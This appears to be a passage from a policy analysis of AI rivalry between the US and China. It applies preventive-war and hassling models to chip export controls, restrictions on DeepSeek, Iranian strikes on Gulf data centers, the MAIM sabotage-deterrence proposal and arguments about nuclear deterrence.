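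*Hassling* (Schram, 2021) analyzes the military version of this choice, in which a state uses low-level operations to weaken a rising state without starting a full war. Schram finds that hassling can prevent a larger war and leave the states involved better off, although scholars and officials often consider it dangerous because a misstep could lead to escalation. He applies the model to Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 airstrike on a suspected reactor in Syria, to American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and to Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014.

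Hassling helps with what political scientists call a commitment problem. A declining state might accept peace if it could count on receiving as much later as it does now, but once the rising state is stronger, it has no reason to keep offering as much. Hassling slows the rise, which reduces what the declining state loses by waiting.

A small example based on the game in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021), a paper on trade barriers, shows how this works. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. Each state values each period half as much as the one before, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 2. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 40% chance from the next period on. The winner takes the whole stream, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.2.

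If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize of 1 in this period. In the next period, the declining state will receive only what it could then win by fighting, 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is worth 0.3 today. Waiting is worth at most 1.3, so the declining state attacks.

Suppose the declining state can spend 0.05 on operations that keep its later chance of winning at 60%. Waiting is then worth up to 1.45 to it, so the two states can reach a deal. The rising state also gains, because it would get 0.4 minus its own costs from a war, but 0.55 from a peace that gives its rival just enough not to attack.

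Liu and Wen leave the power shift unchanged and instead reach peace by shrinking the prize. In their main model, the rising state controls a trade barrier, such as a closed market, which lowers the value of whatever the two states dispute. It can remove the barrier at any time but can't restore it, and a war makes the barrier permanent. If the barrier halves the prize in the example, a war is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the declining state. Waiting is worth up to 0.5 now plus the same 0.3 later, so it prefers peace. After the power shift, the danger of war has passed and the rising state removes the barrier.

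Liu and Wen derive the general conditions. Let p₁ be the declining state's chance of winning now, p its chance after the shift, c its cost of war and δ the weight it gives to the next period. Without a barrier, peace is possible only if

c ≥ [(p₁ − δp)/(1 − δ) − 1] / (1 − δ)

If a barrier cuts the prize to h now and to μ on average in later periods, the condition becomes

c ≥ [δ(μp₁ − p)/(1 − δ) − (1 − p₁)h] / (1 − δ)

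In the example, the right side of the first condition is 0.4, twice the actual cost of war. The right side of the second is −0.2, so any cost of war satisfies it. The rising state must also prefer a small market in peace to a war over a large one.

Liu and Wen apply this to trade between the United States and China. They argue that Chinese barriers helped keep the peace until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that removing them made the trade war of 2018 more likely. In their model, "war" can mean an embargo or very high tariffs, so a broad American ban on chip exports could itself count as war.

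Chip controls are closer to hassling than to the trade barriers in Liu and Wen's model. The declining state imposes chip controls to slow its rival's growth, whereas the trade barriers in the model leave that growth unchanged. The two effects can also occur together. *Hassling as Money Burning* considers low-level conflicts that might continue after a larger war, and finds that they discourage war by reducing what the victor would win.

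The analogy is loose. Hassling, as Schram describes it, replaces a war that would otherwise have happened. Nobody has shown that the United States would have attacked China over AI, so chip controls more likely replaced tolerance than war, and the absence of a war is no evidence that they work. Schram also warns in *When Deterrence Fails* that a state can do worse by becoming better at hassling. If the rising state doesn't know how strongly its rival can respond, it doesn't know how fast it can grow without provoking a response. Similar uncertainty about chip controls could encourage Chinese companies to stockpile chips before the next restriction.

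### The worldwide rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates chip exports. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes it as the latest in a long series of restrictions on AI hardware.

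Earlier controls had concentrated on China and other countries of concern. The new rule required a license to export the most advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for trusted buyers. BIS also gave countries allocations of computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP), a score of a chip's computing capacity. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), each licensed shipment would count against the receiving country's allocation. A company that passed a security review could obtain its own allocation instead. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models whose developers don't publish them.

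BIS said it wanted to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest computing clusters. This is denial, but the rule fails the first of the four checks for a reaction to the events of 2025. It came eight days before the Stargate announcement and two weeks before R1 alarmed investors. DeepSeek had published V3 in December, but officials could hardly have written a worldwide licensing system in the few weeks between V3 and the rule.

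### Congress after DeepSeek

On 29 January, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Michael Waltz, Trump's national security adviser. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked him to consider controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to China. They also wanted strict licensing for countries that resold chips. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the most recent quarter, but most shipments ended up elsewhere.

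On the same day, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that Nvidia's chips powered DeepSeek's model and that the company had found ways around the rules. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025) quotes him as saying of the Chinese, "let them compete, but stop using our tools to compete with us."

Warren and Hawley (2025), senators from opposing parties, sent Lutnick a longer list of requests on 3 February. They wanted him to strengthen the January rule, restrict the H20, act against smuggling and blacklist CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips. They argued that computing power for running finished models could matter even more than computing power for training them, because it determines how quickly China can put AI into its military and surveillance systems.

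Legislation moved more slowly. Senator Hawley had introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China, and in April he was still hoping for "some movement on it," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum* (2025).

The House Select Committee on China published its full report on DeepSeek on 16 April. The announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), repeats a claim that DeepSeek had used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some possibly obtained in breach of export controls. According to Mintz (2025), the committee recommended that the government reward insiders who report violations and that the Commerce Department monitor China's progress toward highly advanced AI. Bas and Coe would expect an observing state to do something close to the second recommendation.

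The committee also asked Nvidia for details of customers from 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reports that Nvidia denied breaking the rules and said its Singapore orders went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China.

In this period lawmakers cited DeepSeek and asked for specific new measures, which is good evidence that R1 changed the debate in Congress. It is harder to establish whether R1 changed the administration's decisions.

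### The H20 license requirement

The H20 was the most advanced chip Nvidia could still sell in China. Nellis and Freifeld explain in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that it was slower at training models than Nvidia's best chips but competitive with some of them at inference. Orders from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had risen after R1 increased demand for low-cost AI models.

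On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 chip to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. It cited the risk that China could use the chips in a supercomputer. The H20 has modest computing speed but exchanges data quickly with memory and with other chips, which matters when thousands of chips work together. According to Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's data exchange speeds. The Commerce Department applied it to AMD's MI308 as well.

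Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, but recorded $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter ending 27 April (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It forecast revenue of $45 billion for the next quarter, about $8 billion, or roughly 15%, less than it would have expected without the restriction.

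Those figures show that denial was costly, but Nvidia and its shareholders bore the cost. In Schram's model, the state that hassles bears the cost itself. When a company bears it instead, officials may restrict too readily, or the company may lobby until they restrict too little. Warren and Hawley blamed lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers for a delay of more than a year in closing an earlier gap in the rules.

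The H20 requirement passes the first check, since it came ten weeks after the House committee asked for it. It also changed existing policy, because the chip had been legal to sell. The link to DeepSeek is less clear from the stated reason, since officials cited supercomputers, which the United States had restricted since 2022, and gave no sign that they were responding to R1. Trump had also ordered a review of export controls on 20 January, before the DeepSeek panic. The committee's full report cannot have caused the decision, since it appeared a week later.

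Trade policy is a serious alternative explanation for the H20 restriction. The restriction came during a tariff fight with Beijing, and the administration agreed that summer to let sales resume. If it had seen the H20 mainly as a threat, it would likely have been slow to lift the restriction. DeepSeek probably made the restriction easier to justify, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

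### The May guidance on Huawei chips

On 13 May BIS said it would not enforce the January rule, two days before companies had to comply. But it also issued new guidance to keep American technology from helping Chinese AI. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) gives the details.

The guidance named three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumed that Huawei had designed or made them with American software or equipment in violation of export controls. An existing rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids people from dealing in goods they know are connected with such a violation. A company that buys an Ascend chip without checking could therefore break American law, even if the chip never passes through the United States. BIS promised not to punish anyone who obtained a chip only to analyze it.

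Other guidance issued that day warned that companies might need a license to supply chips or transfer ones they already had if they knew that the buyer would train models for Chinese firms, and that those models could be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also listed warning signs of smuggling.

Most of this explained how BIS interpreted existing law, so it departed less from earlier policy than the H20 requirement did. The Huawei guidance did little to deprive Chinese developers of chips, because they could still buy Ascends at home and had little to fear from American penalties. It was more likely to discourage buyers in other countries, which could reduce Huawei's revenue and slow its improvement over several years. American chipmakers competing for those buyers also stood to benefit.

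The table applies the four checks to the main decisions.

| Decision | Came after R1? | Official reason | Change from earlier policy | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide rule, January 2025 | No | Spread of the most advanced models and clusters | Large | Next step in controls that began in 2022 |
| H20 requirement, April 2025 | Yes | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | Large | Leverage in the trade dispute |
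| Huawei guidance, May 2025 | Yes | Probable breach of existing rules | Small | Protection of American chip sales |
| Decision not to enforce the worldwide rule, May 2025 | Yes | Not a measure against China | Large, but looser | Industry opposition |

### The gap that non-enforcement left

BIS had announced that it would rescind the January rule but did not formally do so for eighteen months. The delay unintentionally created doubt about an older license requirement (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was outside China. The January rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether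 the requirement still applied.

On 31 May 2026, BIS said that its license requirement also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the requirement had been in place since 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Before the announcement, Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). Asia Times cites industry estimates, first reported by Reuters, that hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached Chinese-owned subsidiaries this way, though nobody has published an exact count. The new guidance allowed legitimate data centers to keep using the chips they already had.

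The legal position was also uncertain. Earlier that month, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

On 16 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the January rule and issued a replacement focused on remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing time from data centers abroad instead of owning chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about the computing power of 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 would have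 been well above the limit.

The rule also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese customers after installing the chips. BIS now also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Legal 500's legal analysis *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) calls these the Trump administration's most significant AI export controls to date.

This is a clearer case of denial than the Huawei guidance because it targets computing power that Chinese developers were already using, and BIS said it wanted to stop them from getting around existing restrictions. But officials were responding to a gap in their own controls rather than to a new Chinese investment.

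### Did the controls fail?

Some argued that R1 proved export controls had failed. The House committee rejected this in its January letter, citing the complaint by DeepSeek's founder about chip bans. Warren and Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure," but they meant that the government had acted too late. They argued that DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 as effectively under timely and properly enforced controls.

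The argument about delay depends on the H800, which Nvidia designed to fall just outside the first controls. Reuters was reporting on the chip by March 2023. The United States banned new sales of it that October, but companies could keep the chips they already owned. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek published V3, which it had trained on H800s. Controls can therefore start to limit companies years after a government announces them, as existing chips wear out or rivals move to faster ones.

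DeepSeek's success fits both accounts, because both predict that a company with a large stock of recent chips could train a good model. A better test is whether Chinese developers later managed without American hardware. If the controls were irrelevant, those developers should have had little interest in the chips that the United States tried to withhold.

Sources conflict on which chips DeepSeek used. The House letter asserted that R1 made extensive use of the H20, but DeepSeek's papers list only H800s for training V3 and R1. The company may have used H20s to answer queries, a task that suits the chip. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the V3 cluster was probably illegal anyway, because it exceeded the limits on supercomputers. The 60,000 chips in the House report would be about thirty times the number in the V3 cluster, but the committee was repeating other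 people's estimates.

In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) added records obtained from Nvidia, which show that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek use its chips more efficiently. One internal report highlighted how few GPU-hours V3 had needed, but it gave the same total that DeepSeek had published, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. Nvidia's help weakens the claim that DeepSeek got around the controls by ingenuity alone. It also shows a weakness of export controls, since a supplier that can't sell its best chips to a customer may still teach the customer to get more out of weaker ones.

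Later evidence suggests Chinese companies still wanted American chips and often found ways to use them. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in part of one quarter, even though it had deliberately weakened the chip. One reason, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), is that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese firms were mass-producing at the time, especially in memory.

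Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute had called for tighter controls, so it is not a neutral source. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed to have found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. DePue made the claim on social media, and it needs confirmation.

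If these reports are right, they suggest that Chinese developers still need American chips and could get them despite the controls. The controls probably made computing power more expensive and harder to get, and they pushed Chinese companies toward foreign data centers, where the US government could restrict their access again. How much this slowed China is unknown, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited access.

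Comparing the best American and Chinese models cannot settle the question either. A Chinese model could be behind because its developers lack chips or because they have less experience. It could be close because restricted chips still reach China, because Nvidia helped the developers, or because, as the House committee alleges of DeepSeek, they trained it on material unlawfully taken from American models. A better test would compare Chinese companies that lost access to chips at different times, but the public record of who had which chips is too poor for that.

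### Limits on using DeepSeek at home

The letters that called for chip controls also called for limits on DeepSeek's products. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi noted that DeepSeek's privacy policy allows it to store users' information on servers in China. They wanted a ban on federal purchases of AI systems based on Chinese models, with exceptions for intelligence and research. They also suggested using Executive Order 13873 to keep Chinese AI out of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The 2019 order lets the Commerce Department block foreign technology on security grounds.

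The April report accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through unsecured networks. It also claimed that DeepSeek altered more than 85% of its responses to suppress content on topics such as democracy and Taiwan. The figure presumably refers to answers on those topics, since most questions to a chatbot don't concern them. On 1 August, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Lutnick about the danger to personal and business data, citing reports that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence services.

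In January 2026, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for rules on the use of Chinese AI models across American industries. He relied partly on a test by CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of R1 on its own computer and found that the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a subject Beijing considers sensitive, though the company could not determine why.

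These proposals differ from chip controls in whose behavior they would restrict.

| Measure | Status | Legal basis | Whose activity it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on buying Chinese AI systems | Requested January 2025 | Federal purchasing rules | American agencies |
| Limits in critical infrastructure | Requested January 2025 | Executive Order 13873 | American operators |
| Rules for industries that use Chinese models | Requested January 2026 | Commerce Department powers over foreign technology | American businesses |
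| H20 license requirement | Imposed April 2025 | Export controls | Exporters, and through them Chinese buyers |
| Remote-access rule | Imposed November 2026 | Export controls | Exporters and data centers that serve Chinese companies |

The first three would protect Americans or their data but leave DeepSeek with the same chips, engineers and models. Banning the app on official devices or stopping people from downloading it also leaves these unchanged. Such a measure may be sensible, but it isn't a preventive response in the sense used in the proliferation models. It requires little of the government that imposes it, and it could make sense even if DeepSeek were years behind its American competitors, because a weak chatbot can also collect private data.

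Banning the app would not stop a company from running R1 on its own hardware, without sending anything to China. Running it locally avoids the privacy problem but not the flaw that CrowdStrike reported, which its testers found in a downloaded copy. A government worried about faulty code would have to regulate the model itself, including versions that American companies host.

Domestic restrictions could still slow a rival in two ways. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi argued that data from American users helps DeepSeek improve its systems, so losing those users would deprive it of useful data. A ban in a large market could also reduce the company's income and make foreign developers less likely to build on its models. Both effects are probably small for DeepSeek, which gives R1 away and can draw on a huge number of users in China. They would matter more if many rich countries banned Chinese models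 altogether. Singh reports that developers at Chinese AI companies were worried in November 2026 that Washington might restrict or ban their open models.

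## Threats and use of force against AI facilities

Force is a stricter form of prevention than export controls. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit data centers in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) reports that this was probably the first deliberate air strike on data centers in any conflict. If so, no government bombed one in the thirteen months after the Stargate announcement. The attack supports the proliferation models only if Iran meant to stop someone from gaining AI capability.

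### Iran's attacks and threats in 2026

AWS said that drones "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out caused further damage. Banking apps and payment services across the region stopped working. More than six months later, an AWS facility in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. AWS had restored five services at each site, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain.

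These were ordinary cloud data centers, much smaller than the campuses that companies build for AI. They may still have done some AI work for the American military, which uses AWS to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody has shown publicly that the damaged sites did. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately hit the Bahrain site to find out what such centers did for the enemy's military and intelligence services. That claim does not fit easily with AWS's account, in which the drone missed the building.

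*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, says Iran very probably chose the Emirati sites on purpose and suggests three reasons. Iran may have wanted to scare foreign investors away from the Gulf and hurt American technology companies, to weaken or probe its enemies' military computing, or to disrupt daily life. It is doubtful that Iran expected the strikes to weaken military computing, since it probably didn't know whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings. RUSI allows for other motives, but none of the three it suggests involves slowing anyone's progress in AI.

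Iran's later threats targeted AI more directly. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets," according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The list included Nvidia, Oracle and G42, the Emirati partner in Stargate UAE. In early April, a senior IRGC officer named the Stargate UAE campus in a video and threatened to destroy it if the United States attacked Iranian power plants and other civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

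In July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Iranian media called this retaliation for an American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant (Daily Pakistan, *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes*). The claim of total destruction is doubtful because in September the Journal described a damaged site that AWS was repairing.

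The last threat came at the end of November, when Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could attack American data centers under construction in the region if the United States resumed its war. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." According to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, he predicted a crash worse than that of 1929 but named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack.

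Iran threatened the Emirati data centers to deter an attack on itself. A state that fears a rival's program should lift its threat if the rival stops building, but in April and again in November, Iran tied its threat to American military action. The Emirates could have abandoned the whole campus without meeting Iran's condition, and the United States could have met it while the campus kept growing.

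The timing also fits this reading. In April, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due to open within the year, so a state trying to prevent the capability had reason to strike soon. Iran instead hit cloud sites that were already working and only threatened the AI campus. Still, Rezaei singled out data centers because of the American money in them, so the investments of 2025 did affect Iran's choices. The build-out made the Gulf a more attractive target in a war that had started for other reasons. American or Israeli forces may also have struck a data center in Tehran in March, according to reports cited in NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

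An attack can slow an AI program even when that was not the attacker's aim. In September, six people told Reuters that the Emirates were revising their plans for the 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE after Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that smaller, hardened sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus. A government that did want to prevent a rival's build-out would notice how little force was needed, because a data center shuts down when it loses enough of its outdoor cooling equipment, even if the chips are untouched.

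### Attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941

States have attacked nuclear programs often enough to show when they resort to force. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The table lists the main ones.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Circumstances |
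|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1944 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Second World War |
| 1980 | Iran | Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1981 | Israel | Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Surprise raid |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1991 | United States | Several sites in Iraq | Gulf War |
| 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | Punishment for defying UN inspections |
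| 1998 | United States and Britain | Plant with tools for making centrifuges, Iraq | Bombing campaign against Iraqi weapons programs |
| 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Surprise raid |

The count ends around 2012, so it leaves out the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

Even this short list overstates how often states use force for prevention, because half of its entries come from wars that were already under way. Iraq bombed Bushehr, a half-built power station, as part of a campaign against Iranian economic and industrial targets. That is the closest nuclear parallel to Iran's attack on AWS, but it is little evidence of whether Iraq feared an Iranian bomb. Outside wars, Fuhrmann finds only a handful of bombings.

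He identifies two features that made a nuclear program look threatening. One was a history of violent conflict between the attacker and the target. Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973 and bombed its reactor, but it did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria was hostile and may have wanted a bomb. The other was authoritarian rule. Every country attacked was undemocratic, though democracies such as Australia, France and India had also considered or built nuclear weapons.

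Governments considering an attack also weighed its chances of success and its likely consequences. The nuclear programs of Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one facility, so a single raid could set them back. A program spread over many sites has no such target. Fear of a wider war or of condemnation held some governments back. India prepared to bomb Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s but called off the raid, partly because officials expected other countries to condemn it.

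The US debate in the early 1960s over attacking China's nuclear program is the best precedent for a strike by one of today's two leading AI powers on the other. President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. His officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons on the facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. China was authoritarian, had fought American troops in Korea only a decade earlier, and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States still decided against an attack, in part because it thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

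An attack on Chinese data centers today would be more dangerous than that one, because China now has nuclear weapons. It would also be less useful, because several large Chinese companies build their own AI systems in different places. A few states have considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival's facilities, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they came nowhere near it.

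The Gulf campuses look more like Osiraq. They stand close together within 200 miles of a hostile state, in a country without nuclear weapons. But Israel attacked Osiraq because it feared what Iraq would do with a bomb, whereas Iran's stated complaint was about American forces and companies, not what the Emirates might do with AI.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In March 2025, six weeks after the Stargate announcement, three Americans proposed that great powers should prevent an AI monopoly by threatening each other's projects. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive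 bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the bid. They argue that the threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and by building data centers far from cities.

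In the model of Debs and Monteiro, this lowers the cost of an attack. The observing state in the earlier example tolerated the rival's program because the gain of 0.27 was smaller than the war cost of 0.6. If it could disable the program by sabotage at a cost of 0.05, it would benefit from attacking a rival that it knew had invested. The rival would then not invest as long as the chance of detection was above 81.5%, and neither state would have to carry out an attack.

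That result assumes that an attack always works. If sabotage succeeds only with probability s, the investing state stays out when

(1 − ps) δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k

so the product of p and s has to reach 81.5%. With detection at 90%, sabotage would have to succeed about nine times in ten. If it succeeded half the time, even perfect detection would not deter anyone. The cost of 0.05 is also optimistic, because it leaves out the risk that the victim retaliates. If sabotage could easily lead to war between nuclear powers, its expected cost rises back toward the level at which the observing state prefers to put up with the program.

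Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, discusses several objections to MAIM that concern that risk. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. RAND commissioned the collection with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

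Retaliation deters a saboteur only if the victim can work out who did it. A missile attack on American data centers would leave no doubt about who was responsible, but a cyberattack might, and some acts of sabotage are too small for a threat of nuclear retaliation to be believable. Retaliation in kind may not frighten a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly lose its own weaker AI projects if its rival lost stronger ones. Mueller also doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, even if it wanted to, because the industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs to private companies.

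MAIM also lacks a clear rule for when to attack. Under the phrase "an aggressive bid for dominance", a government would have to decide whether a 1-gigawatt or a 10-gigawatt campus qualifies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests in the same collection that military threats should back up agreed safety and security standards, as a last resort against states that violate them in extreme ways. That would give the target a clear way to avoid attack, but the two governments would first have to agree on the standards and how to check compliance.

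Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite of mutual vulnerability. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals gain little by trying. The Emirates' plan to spread one campus over several hardened sites follows the same logic. It also shares a drawback that Mueller notes in protection generally, which is that the builder pays up front and gives up some efficiency, while an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed.

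### Why nuclear weapons would keep deterring

All these proposals assume that AI could give one state an advantage worth fighting over. In an essay in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that it could when both sides have nuclear weapons. States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could destroy its cities, he writes, but nuclear weapons let a small state threaten a large one's cities directly. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make an invasion too dangerous to attempt.

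To escape this situation, a country with superior AI would need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or block every weapon the rival fired back. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles and hit them almost at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody can rehearse, and Fearon concludes that not even a very capable AI could give the country's leaders a trustworthy estimate of their chances. The rival could also add decoys and move its weapons at random. A perfect missile defense would face similar problems, and a desperate state could still smuggle a bomb into the country.

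Fearon argues that AI would change little about what a nuclear state could win by fighting. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this differs from the usual argument that a nuclear war would cost too much. If w_T(1) were 0.35 instead of 0.6, the gain from the capability would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. That is less than the capability's cost of 0.05, and far less than the lower of the two war costs in the example. An observing state would have no reason to attack, and the investing state would build only for commercial or other nonmilitary reasons.

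Fearon allows that better targeting could help a state seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Improvements in AI could also push states into costly changes to their nuclear forces. So his argument is strongest against a war to conquer a nuclear power and weaker for regional disputes, where the conventional balance matters more.

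Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND reach a compatible conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They consider preventive war unlikely in general, but more likely when a state is protecting its own monopoly on advanced AI than when it is trying to stop a rival from gaining one. This fits the model. A state that is behind has to guess how much its rival's project will be worth and risks war with a strong opponent. A state that already has a working monopoly knows what it would lose, and its new capability may reduce its losses from an attack.

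If that argument is right, the leading state was a greater worry in 2025 than the one catching up. But the United States had no monopoly to defend after DeepSeek released R1, and a strike could not have taken back a model that anyone could download. American officials restricted chip exports, which were likely to slow the next generation of Chinese models with far less risk than a strike.

### What leaders believe

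A leader who has not accepted Fearon's reasoning could still attack. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect AI to do than on what it can do. A government convinced that its rival is about to gain an invincible weapon may attack even if it is wrong. Mueller compares this to Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position would otherwise become hopeless.

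He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what advanced AI will do for its power. Companies have the opposite incentive, since bold claims attract investors. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate, for example, presented a private venture as a strategic capability that would protect America's national security, and an anxious official in Beijing could have read it as a huge military program.

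Mueller also explains why China's leaders might react calmly to such an announcement. They may be content to let American companies reach each milestone first and then copy them, expecting to use the technology better. Under that strategy, destroying American data centers would be self-defeating, and stealing from American laboratories would be a priority. China's leaders may also doubt that Washington could control a powerful system owned by a private laboratory.

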